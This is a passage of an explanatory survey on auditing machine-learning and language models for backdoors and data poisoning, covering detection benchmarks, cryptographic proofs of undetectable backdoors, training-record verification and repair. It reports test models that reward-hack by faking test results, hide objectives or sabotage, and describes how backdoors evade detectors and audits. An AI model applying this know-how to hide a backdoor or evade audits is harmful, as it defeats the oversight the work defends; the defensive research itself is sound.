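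Minder and colleagues gave an AI agent the method's results for 33 fine-tuned models and asked it what each had learned. With five further prompts per model, the agent identified at least the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 prompts. When a more detailed description was required, the first agent succeeded for 30% of the models and the chat-only agent for 1%. The broad-subject standard was not very demanding, since for a model trained on false facts about baking, it was enough to say that the training was about cakes. Because all 33 models had unusual training, the experiment doesn't show how often the agent would find something suspicious in an ordinary model.

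The method depends on having an earlier version that the auditor trusts. An activation in the fine-tuned model is the sum $a + s$, where $a$ is what the earlier version computed and $s$ is the shift that fine-tuning caused. Since $a$ is usually much larger, $s$ is hard to see until the auditor subtracts $a$. If the earlier version already contained the planted behaviour, the subtraction removes what the auditor is looking for. A dishonest supplier who provides both versions could arrange this.

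The earlier version can be older than the immediate predecessor. For some models trained on false facts, Minder and colleagues used the original pretrained model as the reference, so the difference also included all the training that had turned it into a chatbot. The agent did about as well as before.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a kind of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by favouring cake-related text in every context, because none of the documents raises the loss when it does. They tested this by undoing the shift along the direction they had found. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

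If that is the cause, ordinary documents in the fine-tuning data should weaken the trace, because a constant bias towards cakes raises the loss on those documents. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 about a planted topic did make the trace much fainter. With equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify more than the broad subject. The models also learned the planted facts less well, though for two of the three the drop was fairly small.

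An attacker who poisons pretraining gets far more dilution than this by default. In their agent study, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, or one token for every 999 clean ones. A trigger should weaken the trace further, because random web text seldom contains it and the poisoning need not change the model's activations on text without it. None of the 33 models had such a trigger.

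### Unusual training and poisoned training

An auditor can find out what a model learned without finding out whether somebody poisoned it. *Localize-and-Detect* is useful here because Sun and colleagues also tested clean models trained on the same tasks as the poisoned ones.

Their method needs a fine-tuned model, its earlier version and prompts for 141 tasks. It measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ on each task and keeps the three tasks with the largest differences. It then samples many responses to those tasks' prompts from both models and searches for a string of words that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the earlier version's. If it finds one, it reports the task and the string.

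Sun and colleagues tried this on 108 poisoned Llama models and 108 poisoned Qwen models, most of which had about 8 billion weights or slightly fewer. Each had trained on 1,000 ordinary examples and between 10 and 50 poisoned ones. These are the main results:

| Models tested | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned Llama models | Correct task reported for 56 of 108 | 52% |
| Llama models in which the poison worked well | Correct task reported for 45 of 53 | 85% |
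| Poisoned Qwen models | Correct task reported for 61 of 108 | 56% |
| Clean models | 1 of 30 flagged | 3% |

The second row includes only models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their responses on the target task. Many of the misses were therefore attacks that had only partly succeeded. But the method depends on the list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the target task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean.

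This method uses only the models' outputs, and examining their activations did not improve it. For the Llama models, ranking tasks by the difference in output probabilities put the right task in the top three in 73 of 108 cases. Ranking them by differences in the final layer's activations did so in 25 cases, and by differences in the output of that layer's attention mechanism in 29. The output comparison used more prompts, but it still succeeded in 66 cases when it used the same number of prompts as the other two.

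The activations gave much better results when Sun and colleagues compared each poisoned model with clean models, including one trained on the same task. The right task was then in the top three all 108 times. But the attention measure also ranked the target tasks first in three clean models that had trained on them, so it was detecting that a model had trained on the task, whether or not the examples were poisoned.

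Minder and colleagues' method has the same limitation in principle. If it shows that a model's last round of training was about cakes, the auditor still has to decide whether that was intended. A company that ordered a customer service model would have good reason to question such training, but a bakery might not.

### TrojAI's final results

TrojAI began in 2020 and ran a series of contests for research teams. In a typical round, the organisers trained many models, planted backdoors in some, and tested each team's detector on models the team had never seen. The teams settled on two approaches.

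The first, *weight analysis*, computes statistics from the weights, such as the eigenvalues of the weight matrices, without running the model. It gives these statistics to a classifier trained on models labelled clean or poisoned. The method is fast and works best on small models when many labelled models are available for training. In large models the poison changes the statistics too little to stand out.

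The second, *trigger inversion*, is the approach that Neural Cleanse used. It needs far more computing power but did better as the models grew. In the following selection of rounds, the AUC is the highest that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion by three of the teams:

| Round | Models | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Classifiers of positive and negative reviews | 0.95 |
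| September 2021 | Question answering | 0.92 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 |
| November 2023 | Android malware detectors | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Detectors of malicious network traffic | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Language models | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models contrasts with the report's summary, which calls large language models a "security crisis" and existing detection methods obsolete. The conditions of the contest explain much of the difference. To qualify for that round, a backdoor had to work more than 95% of the time, and the triggers and responses were fixed strings of text. The evaluators later reran the four leading detectors, which had all scored 1.00, on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. The strongest backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents produced the malicious command in about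 51% of single tries, too few to qualify for the contest.

Weaker backdoors did not always evade detection. In a round on question answering, a typical submitted detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05 when the evaluators switched to weaker backdoors.

False positives were a persistent problem. Clean models learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector that searches for inputs with an outsized effect will find some of these. TrojAI's researchers call them "natural trojans". An attacker could exploit them, so flagging one is not entirely a mistake, but it doesn't show whether anyone tampered with the model. Many detectors also depended on details such as the learning rate and the length of training, which suggests that teams had tuned them to each round.

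Once an auditor has found a backdoor, removing it is still difficult. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain they have completely removed one without damaging the model. Partial removal is becoming more practical. *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026) describes new methods that in some tests cut attack success from nearly 100% to 10% or less.

### What auditors do with the evidence

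A tool can expose a clue that the auditor fails to understand, so some researchers test whole investigations. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a blind contest in which four teams examined a language model with a hidden objective. The objective was to exploit flaws in the system that had scored the model's answers during training. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three teams found it. Those three could examine the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The result is encouraging for auditors with full access, but searching the data also helped, so the contest doesn't show how much of the success came from the weights.

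AuditBench, the collection of 56 test models that Sheshadri and colleagues built, allows a more direct comparison because the same AI investigator tried each tool on every model. Five of the tools worked on the models' internals. They included a sparse autoencoder and an *activation oracle*, a language model that describes another model's activations in words.

The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing. On the models with stronger training against confessing, the investigator did three to four percentage points worse with the tools than without them. One tool, which adjusts the activations to make a model more honest, reduced the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Models often responded to it by admitting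 to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

For some behaviours, the internal tools made a large difference. With chat alone, the investigator found one model's scepticism of AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with the sparse autoencoder and in 14 with the activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with a black-box tool that supplied the first words of the model's answers while another language model wrote the prompts.

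In another case, the investigator didn't use the evidence it had. A test model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder picked out a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The investigator ran on a relatively small model, so a more capable model might make better use of the same tools.

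AuditBench doesn't measure false positives, because every model in it has a hidden behavior. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included clean models. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. The sample is tiny, and the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did.

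### Are individual neurons readable?

A *neuron* is one unit in a layer, with its own incoming and outgoing weights, and its activation is a single number. A common view is that single neurons are hard to interpret because each one responds to several unrelated concepts. On this view, an auditor has to separate the concepts mixed together in the activations before interpreting them, and sparse autoencoders were developed for this purpose.

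If this view is wrong, auditors could inspect neurons directly instead of relying on a sparse autoencoder that might have missed the feature they need. But in a model with 500,000 neurons, even 1% without a clear function would still leave 5,000 to explain. A backdoor also doesn't need a neuron of its own. In the version of the bank's classifier where 1,000 weights share the change, each weight has moved by only about 0.25, so an auditor could know exactly what every input means and still see nothing odd.

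Methods for editing models suggest that some knowledge can be located within a model. Reese and colleagues describe a method that treats part of a middle layer as a lookup table and changes a single fact by rewriting one entry. But the editor starts with the fact, runs sentences about it through the model, and sees which activations respond. An auditor who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't choose which sentences to run.

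### Test models and real poisoning

The language models in TrojAI, AuditBench and the studies by Minder and Sun all got their hidden behaviour through fine-tuning, usually on a small and unusual dataset. This probably makes them easier to catch than a model poisoned during pretraining, and Sheshadri and colleagues give the same warning about their own test models. Minder and colleagues found that the broad training used to produce an ordinary chatbot left little or no trace in the models they examined.

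TrojAI offers some evidence, though only for smaller models, that some methods can still detect a backdoor when the poison is present from the start of training. Its organisers trained models from scratch on poisoned data where they could. This made weight analysis harder, because the models had less in common than fine-tuned copies of a single original. But trigger inversion worked better on these models than on fine-tuned ones, and its AUC of about 0.9 on image classifiers came from models trained from scratch.

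Poisoning a language model in pretraining weakens the comparison of activations more than it weakens the other methods, because there may be no clean earlier version to compare against. An auditor could compare the finished model with the pretrained one, but in Hu and colleagues' experiment both would contain the backdoor. Their backdoor became much more reliable during fine-tuning on clean data, so an auditor who saw the change might mistakenly search the fine-tuning examples for the poison.

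Running these detectors on models like Hu and colleagues' would be a better test than running them on another set of narrowly fine-tuned models. It would still only test them against an attacker who wasn't expecting them. Attackers who know which detectors an auditor will use can often prepare a model to get past them, and for some backdoors there are proofs that no efficient test will work.

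## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors

For certain backdoors, there are proofs that no practical detector can work unless standard assumptions in cryptography are false. These proofs apply to future detectors too, whereas an attack that has only been shown to evade existing detectors might be caught by a better one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) started this line of research.

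"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any rejection into an approval by changing a few trivial details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and it could sell this as a service.

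### What "undetectable" means

Let a detector *D* be any program that examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. A backdoor is *computationally undetectable* if, for every detector that runs in a feasible amount of time,

$$\bigl|\Pr[D(\text{backdoored}) = 1] - \Pr[D(\text{clean}) = 1]\bigr| \le \text{negl}(n)$$

Here $n$ measures the level of security, like the length of an encryption key. "Feasible" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, and $\text{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. In practice the detector would have an AUC of 0.5. This result is much worse for the defender than Rice's theorem, which only rules out a detector that is right about every program.

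Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved one theorem about auditors who can only query a model and another about auditors who can see everything in it.

The query-only theorem applies to any training procedure. It assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, the company can add a backdoor so that nobody limited to queries can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, whether they run three thousand tests or three billion. This version doesn't hide the backdoor in the weights, so reading them might reveal that the model contains something extra, but the bank still couldn't feasibly find an input that sets off the backdoor.

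The full-access theorem covers certain simple networks with one hidden layer. The training procedure picks that layer's weights at random and keeps them fixed, so only the final layer learns from the data. The company runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even if the bank inspects all the weights, the training data and the random numbers, it can't feasibly tell whether the model has a backdoor.

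### Why a detector would break cryptography

The proof of the full-access theorem starts by supposing that a good detector exists. Cryptographers know of ways to generate numbers that contain a secret pattern but look random, and they believe that no feasible program can tell these numbers from truly random ones. Anyone with the detector could do so as follows:

1. Take a batch of numbers that might contain the pattern.
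2. Use them as the random weights of a network, and train the final layer normally.
3. Run the detector on the finished network.
4. If it raises the alarm more often for one kind of batch than for the other, it has told the two kinds apart.

Every step is feasible, so the detector can't exist if the cryptographers' assumption is right. For one of the two network designs, the assumption concerns problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same problems. The argument covers spectral signatures, probes, and any other feasible method, including those not yet invented.

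The guarantee doesn't cover language models, whose training adjusts all the layers, or logs of how people use the model. To use this backdoor, the company has to submit altered applications, and anyone who sees one next to its original can alter other applications in the same way. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes code for activating the lattice-based backdoor but doesn't implement the link to the hard problem that the guarantee depends on.

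Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also proved that a backdoor can survive further training, by showing how to rebuild any network so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent never changes its weights. However, a network that didn't respond to fine-tuning at all would make most customers suspicious. Whether the backdoors in the full-access theorem can survive further training remains open.

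### Newer versions

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out a weakness in the lattice-based version. The backdoor is undetectable, but it gives the company no special power, because someone without the key can feasibly manipulate the model even more effectively than the company can with it.

Their own backdoor does give the company such power, and it works in deep networks. The first layer must be random and must compress the input. The later layers can be of many kinds, as long as small changes in their input cause only small changes in their output, and large changes cause large ones. For any input, someone with the key can find a different input that produces almost the same output, which isn't feasible without the key. In a system that matches photographs, this could produce a false match.

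This backdoor is nearly undetectable even for a detector with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses $n$ numbers into $m$, such a detector's advantage over guessing is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses a million numbers into a hundred, this bound is about 0.01.

Honestly trained networks of this kind contain the same sort of pairs, but nobody knows where they are. The backdoored network is therefore hardly different from a clean one. The important difference is that the company knows one of its weak points, and no inspection of the weights could reveal what the company knows.

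Standard image classifiers are also vulnerable if the attacker can edit their weights, according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026). Here "undetectable" means a detector can't tell the edited model from a clean one with random noise added to its weights. A customer who had the hash of the original file would still notice the edit.

### Attackers who supply only data

The full-access theorem applies to an attacker who runs the training. It shows that a model can contain a backdoor even when its training data is clean, so the bank could read every training example and find nothing wrong. By contrast, someone who plants documents on the web controls some of the data but not the training procedure or its random numbers. The theorem leaves open whether this attacker could plant a backdoor that is equally hard to detect.

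Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues thought it unlikely that poisoned data alone could plant an undetectable backdoor, citing the spectral signatures method of Tran and colleagues. That method is weak evidence about language models, because its guarantee is useless when poison makes up a tiny share of the data.

Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) proves the narrower result that poisoned labels can't plant a trigger rule that nobody else could work out. If training on poisoned examples teaches a model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn the rule equally well. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning.

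Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under a simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models classified new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. Under a harder rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, both sides' models did no better than guessing on new lists. The attacker's models still scored 82% to 87% on the lists they had trained on, because they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

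Kaneko stresses that working out the rule is different from detecting or removing a backdoor. A defender who already has thousands of labelled triggers has little need for a detector. In a more realistic test, the defender used trigger inversion on the poisoned model to find likely triggers. The triggers required up to ten strings to appear together. With one or two strings, this method worked as well as having correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed. The search also targeted the exact sentence that the attacker had planted, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

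The proof does not cover poisoned text that an attacker has optimised against a secret, as Bouaziz and colleagues did in *Winter Soldier* by matching gradients. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic secrecy this way, but such an attack remains possible in principle.

### Hiding from detection and surviving repair

In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) used image classifiers to measure a trade-off faced by attackers who can only add training data. A backdoor planted with many poisoned images is hard to remove but easy to detect, while one planted with few is harder to detect but doesn't survive repair.

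Their repair method retrains the suspect model on a small set of trusted images, keeping the weights close to their old values while pushing the activations away from their old pattern. The reasoning is that a data poisoner controls what the model learns but not which weights encode it, so a clean set of weights probably exists nearby. The method used 500 images for CIFAR-10 (1% of the training data) and about 31,000 for the much larger ImageNet (2.5%). It repaired the models after every existing poisoning attack they tested, and accuracy fell by at most 2%.

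Backdoors were harder to detect and remove when the attacker could choose which weights carried them. This fits the theory, in which the strongest results also assume an attacker who controls more than the data. But these experiments covered only image models, and the results seemed to depend on model size, as attacks on larger models were easier to detect but harder to repair.

Later work on image models suggests that data poisoners can hide fairly well from a particular test. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studied a test that looks for directions in which a small change to the input has an unusually large effect on the model's loss. In a simplified mathematical model of a wide network, the signal that the test looks for is

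$$\Lambda = \frac{r^2}{\ell^4}\,(\Delta f)^2$$

where $\Delta f$ is how far the poison shifts the output for an input with the trigger, $r$ is the distance between that input and the poisoned examples, and $\ell$ is the distance over which one example influences another. Reducing $r$ from $\ell$ to a tenth of $\ell$ raises the poison's effect from 61% to 99.5% of its maximum but makes the signal about 37 times weaker. In experiments on real image networks, Granziol found that attacks began to work at lower shares of poison than the test could pick up.

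Training a network to be less sensitive to its inputs weakened the poison but also made the network fit its ordinary data less well. The paper calls some of these attacks "provably spectrally undetectable", meaning that this family of tests cannot detect them. A different test might still find them, whereas the cryptographic theorems rule out detection by any feasible test.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

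A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution decides which input will be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger and differs from the clean function on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
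4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

Both functions must come from a known class, such as decision trees up to a certain size. The defender can read the function's full description. With unlimited computing power, the best possible chance of winning is

$$\max\bigl(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

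where $\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)$ means a quantity proportional to $d\,\varepsilon$, up to constant factors. The number $d$ is the class's *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. The defender almost always wins if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, so rare triggers are easier to recognise, although they are harder to find by testing.

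The defender collects the suspect function's outputs on a small random sample of inputs, learns a new function from them, and checks the new function's output on the suspicious input. A small sample will probably miss every input that the backdoor affects, so the new function should give the clean output. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. The method runs in feasible time for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently.

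This guarantee would be difficult to apply to a large language model. A network with billions of weights usually has a VC dimension at least that large, so the guarantee would cover only triggers rarer than about one input in billions. It also requires the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger, but real attackers choose their own. Christiano and colleagues need this restriction because otherwise the attacker could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

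### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender can remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one, and compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

The approach grew out of older work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program for addition and subtraction gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. A user can still add $x$ and $y$ reliably without finding out which inputs the program gets wrong. The user picks a random number $u$, has the program compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then has it add the two results. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer gives the right sum almost every time.

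Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods work on backdoored models for several kinds of task:

- If the correct answers are close to a function with a few strong patterns, which includes shallow decision trees, the defender can produce a whole clean model. The proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely.
- If the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial, the defender can produce a clean answer for one input at a time. In the basic linear version this takes no new training data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables.

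The clean answers are essentially the same whichever accurate model the defender started from, so a backdoor can't influence them much. The defender only needs to query the model and doesn't have to trust the company that made it. The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a random sample. The security guarantee also assumes that the task's correct answers follow one of these patterns.

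Cleaning a model this way loses some accuracy. In the basic method for linear functions, a task with 1,000 input variables needs a model that is usually accurate to within 1/20,000 to guarantee answers accurate to within 1. A refined version reduces this loss considerably if the errors in the real data are not malicious. But nobody has shown that good answers to prompts follow any of these patterns, so the theorems don't yet offer a way to clean a language model.

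### Obfuscated software

Cryptography can hide backdoors in ordinary programs too. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* rewrites a program so that, given two programs with the same behaviour and size, nobody can feasibly tell which one was rewritten. Christiano and colleagues proved that if this kind of obfuscation and one-way functions both exist, as most cryptographers believe, no defender with feasible computing power can do noticeably better than guessing in the trigger game when the attacker may use any reasonably small program. The result applies to programs in general, whether or not they were trained.

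Known methods of obfuscation are too slow for practical use, and an obfuscated program looks obfuscated, so a customer could refuse to run it and ask for readable source code. Bogdanov and colleagues make a related criticism of a 2024 result that used obfuscation to hide backdoors in language models. The method works only if the honest models also contain obfuscated programs, which real ones don't.

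Customers can't get a readable version of a model's weights, because even an honest developer doesn't have one. The backdoors in the full-access theorem need no unusual code to conceal them, since the honest procedure also fills the first layer with random numbers that have no explanation.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues mention a software precedent that also involves unexplained numbers: Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator that NIST once made a standard. Its design was public, but whoever chose its fixed constants could have kept a secret that predicts the generator's output. Reading the code could not show whether anyone had such a secret. Cryptographers now prefer constants that anyone can recalculate from a public recipe.

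The bank could protect itself in a similar way by not letting the company choose the random numbers. The bank could supply them itself or have several parties, at least one of them honest, generate them together. It would then require proof that the company used those numbers and followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that this works only if the company is just renting out computing power. If the bank is also paying for expertise, the company designs the training procedure, so the bank has no agreed procedure to check the training against.

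## Keeping and checking records of how a model was made

A bank that can't learn enough from a finished model can ask the developer how it was made. With ordinary software, a reproducible build lets outsiders repeat the compilation and compare the results. To do the same with a model, they would need to know the training data and its order, the starting weights, and the random numbers used. The developer has to record all this during training, because nobody can work it out afterwards from the weights.

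### Data logs, checkpoints and seeds

A data log lists every document in the order in which the model trained on it. The developer can make the log *append-only*, so that nobody can change old entries unnoticed, by chaining the entries together. If $d_i$ is document number $i$ and $H$ is the function that computes a hash, then

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, d_i)$$

Each hash in the log of training documents is computed from a document and the previous hash, so changing or removing one document changes every later hash. The developer deposits the latest hash with an outsider at regular intervals. If an insider later rewrites the log, its hashes will no longer match the deposited ones.

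Such a log adds little to the cost of training. For the hypothetical corpus of 87 billion documents that Banerjee and Aarne describe, the hashes would take up about 2.8 terabytes and the text roughly 400 terabytes. But an investigator looking for poison also needs the documents and a record of where each came from. Developers may have reasons not to keep the documents, such as copyright disputes or requests to delete personal data.

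An unaltered log can still be false from the start, because an insider might leave out the poisoned documents. The auditor therefore needs a way to check the log against the weights. Developers already save *checkpoints*, copies of the weights at intervals during training, so that they can restart after a crash. If they also sign each checkpoint and log its hash, an auditor can test whether training from one checkpoint on the listed documents produces the next. Repeating part of the training this way is called *replay*.

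Replaying the training also requires the same random numbers. Training programs use these to set the initial weights and shuffle the data, and usually generate them from one starting number, the *seed*. Recording the seed is not enough to rule out manipulation, because a dishonest developer could try many seeds and keep a convenient one. In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor in an image classifier just by choosing the order of clean training examples.

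A *seed commitment* removes this choice. The developer deposits hashes of the dataset and of a secret number. The auditor then supplies a second number, and the two numbers together determine the seed. This would also block the undetectable backdoors that depend on tampered random numbers, provided the auditor checks that the developer used the agreed seed.

### How much an auditor has to replay

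Replaying a whole training run takes about as much computation as training the model, so an auditor would probably replay a random sample of the segments between checkpoints. Hu and colleagues' run of about 120,000 updates, with a checkpoint every 1,000, would have 120 segments. If an insider added unlogged documents to ten of them, an auditor who replayed 30 would have a 95% chance of replaying at least one of those ten. If the insider used only one segment, the chance would be 25%.

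One segment might be enough for a simple backdoor. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiments contained about 420,000 tokens, which would fit in one of Hu and colleagues' batches. A backdoor learned all at once might fade during later training, but an insider could reduce that risk by adding the documents near the end. Spot checks are therefore better at deterring insiders than at ruling out a small insertion.

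### Why replay is hard

Computers round their results, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In a common 32-bit number format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format isn't precise enough to store 100,000,001. Subtracting 100 million then leaves 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 leaves 1. Training hardware splits long sums among many processors, and the order of addition can depend on which one finishes first. Different types of chip also divide the work differently. Each update starts from the previous weights, so small differences between runs can grow.

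*Proof-of-Learning*, a 2021 paper by Jia and colleagues, dealt with this by having the auditor accept a recorded checkpoint if the replayed one is close enough. Other researchers later produced false records that passed. A tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding errors can also let deliberate changes through.

In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh removed the need for the tolerance. The developer calculates with more precision than the model needs and then rounds, which removes most of the differences between machines. Two machines can still round a number in opposite directions if it lies almost exactly halfway between two rounded values, so the developer records the direction in those cases and the auditor rounds the same way. With this method, three types of graphics chip produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for a language model with 117 million.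 The largest commercial models are thousands of times bigger, and the auditor still has to pay for all the training it repeats.

A cryptographic proof would let the auditor check the training without replaying it. Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented in 2024, proves that a developer followed the training procedure on a fixed dataset, without revealing the data. Checking the proof takes a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes per update for a network with 10 million weights, trained on 16 images at a time. At that rate, proofs for 120,000 updates would take almost three and a half years to produce.

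Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's 2023 paper, which introduced the term *proof of training data*, proposed a test that takes far less computation than replay. A model temporarily fits the examples it has just seen unusually well, so an auditor with the checkpoints can measure the loss on each logged batch and look for this dip. The test is well suited to catching a log that lists documents the developer never used. But poisoning usually involves documents that the developer used and didn't list, and a few hundred of those among billions would barely affect the result.

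### Backdoors added after training

Even a perfect replay only confirms the weights. Before a model runs, a compiler often translates it into instructions for a particular kind of chip, and Clifford and colleagues showed that an attacker can add a backdoor at this step, in an attack they call ImpNet (abstract reprinted in Schneier, 2022, *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System*). The training data and original weights can be clean, so an auditor would find nothing wrong in the data log or the signed checkpoints.

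Clifford and colleagues conclude that some backdoors can be detected reliably only at the stage where somebody inserts them. Ross Anderson, one of the team, wrote that users need to establish the provenance of the whole chain, including the software tools and the order of the data. As with Thompson's attack, independent compilation should help. If the compiler always gives the same output for the same input, a second party could compile the approved weights with a trusted copy of it and compare the two results.

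| What the attacker does | Useful record | What an auditor could find |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps or edits the finished weights | Signed hash of the approved weights | The file's hash doesn't match |
| Trains the model on data outside the log | Data log and signed checkpoints | Replaying that segment gives different weights |
| Tampers with the random numbers | Seed commitment | The agreed seed gives different numbers |
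| Adds a backdoor during compilation (ImpNet) | Hashes of the compiler and the compiled model | Independent compilation gives a different result |
| Plants poison that the developer collects normally | Data log with the source of each document | No mismatch, but a way to trace the poison later |

When poisoned data enters through normal channels, the log helps only after somebody notices strange behaviour. An investigator can then look for the documents responsible, see who supplied them, check what else came from the same source, and list the other models trained on data from that source.

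### Repairing a poisoned model

SolarWinds could fix Orion by removing the added code and recompiling the program. The closest equivalent for a model is to remove the poisoned documents and retrain from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on them. To do this, the developer must know which documents to remove and still have such a checkpoint.

Retraining from a clean checkpoint may take fairly little compute if the poison was in the fine-tuning data, because the pretrained model is itself a clean checkpoint. Poisoned pretraining data is much harder to deal with, because developers usually shuffle the data, which would scatter 250 poisoned documents across the whole run. On average, the first would appear after only 0.4% of training, so going back to a clean checkpoint would save almost no compute. If an insider had inserted all the poison near the end of the run, retraining would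 take far less.

The poison may also have spread to other models. Companies train new models on the outputs of old ones, and those outputs can pass on a trait even when they look harmless, an effect called subliminal learning. To find every affected model, the developer needs a record of which models came from which.

Training the poisoned model further costs much less than starting again but is less reliable. *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, an article about the gibberish experiments, reports that 50 to 100 good examples largely fixed a simple backdoor. Those examples taught the model to ignore the trigger, so the developer would have to know the trigger. Microsoft notes that without that knowledge, several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors from Anthropic's sleeper agents. In Hu and colleagues' agents, clean fine-tuning even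 made the backdoor more reliable.

In 115 experiments, Huang and colleagues tested ways to remove backdoors from agents without knowing the trigger. Vaughan (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics*, describes the results as encouraging but incomplete. A developer who isn't sure that a repair worked can still monitor the model in use and block harmful actions.

Repairing a model doesn't undo what it has already done. In the fictional scenario that opens *AI Integrity*, the developer discovers that its coding agent is compromised nine months after the attack begins. By then the agent has written much of the country's new software. Companies and the government have to rewrite years of work because they can't tell safe code from poisoned code. Records of which code the agent wrote, and the inputs it was responding to, would reduce that work, especially if investigators had identified the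 trigger.

### What developers might track

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note from January, sets out three scenarios for how well AI companies protect themselves:

- **Plan A:** the company stops anyone from swapping a widely deployed model, audits each finished model, and tracks all its training data in a tamper-proof way.
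- **Plan B:** the company prevents swaps and audits its models, but doesn't track the data.
- **Plan C:** the company only audits its models.

The note's author suspects that leading companies are currently in Plan C, where an attacker has no need to poison anything. It would probably be easier to fine-tune a disloyal copy of the model and swap it for the one that passed the audit. Better auditing methods can't prevent this, but ordinary security measures can, such as checking the hash of the model in use.

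Forethought expects Plan B to prove inadequate in the end, because an attacker could use any password as a trigger and the auditors would have no data to search. One proposed defence is to plant ten known passwords and train the model to ignore them, in the hope that it will also ignore the attacker's. Forethought presents this as a research question rather than a tested method.

Plan A also has gaps. An attacker might keep testing poisoned data against the company's filter until some passes, or use a half-trained copy of the model to design harmless-looking data. Forethought therefore suggests that companies limit who knows how their filters work and take extra care with data created midway through training.

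According to the note, companies will more likely than not have adopted Plan A by the time data poisoning could cause a catastrophe, because AI systems capable of that much harm could also speed up the engineering work of tracking the data. This is plausible, but the companies would still have to prioritize that work. Forethought thinks Plan B is the most likely outcome if superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

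### Do attackers or defenders have the advantage?

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) argues that secret loyalties, unlike misaligned behaviour that emerges by accident, give defenders a beneficiary to look for, because each one serves a particular person or organisation. The paper also mentions a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This case shows that such favouritism can be discovered, but not that anyone planted it.

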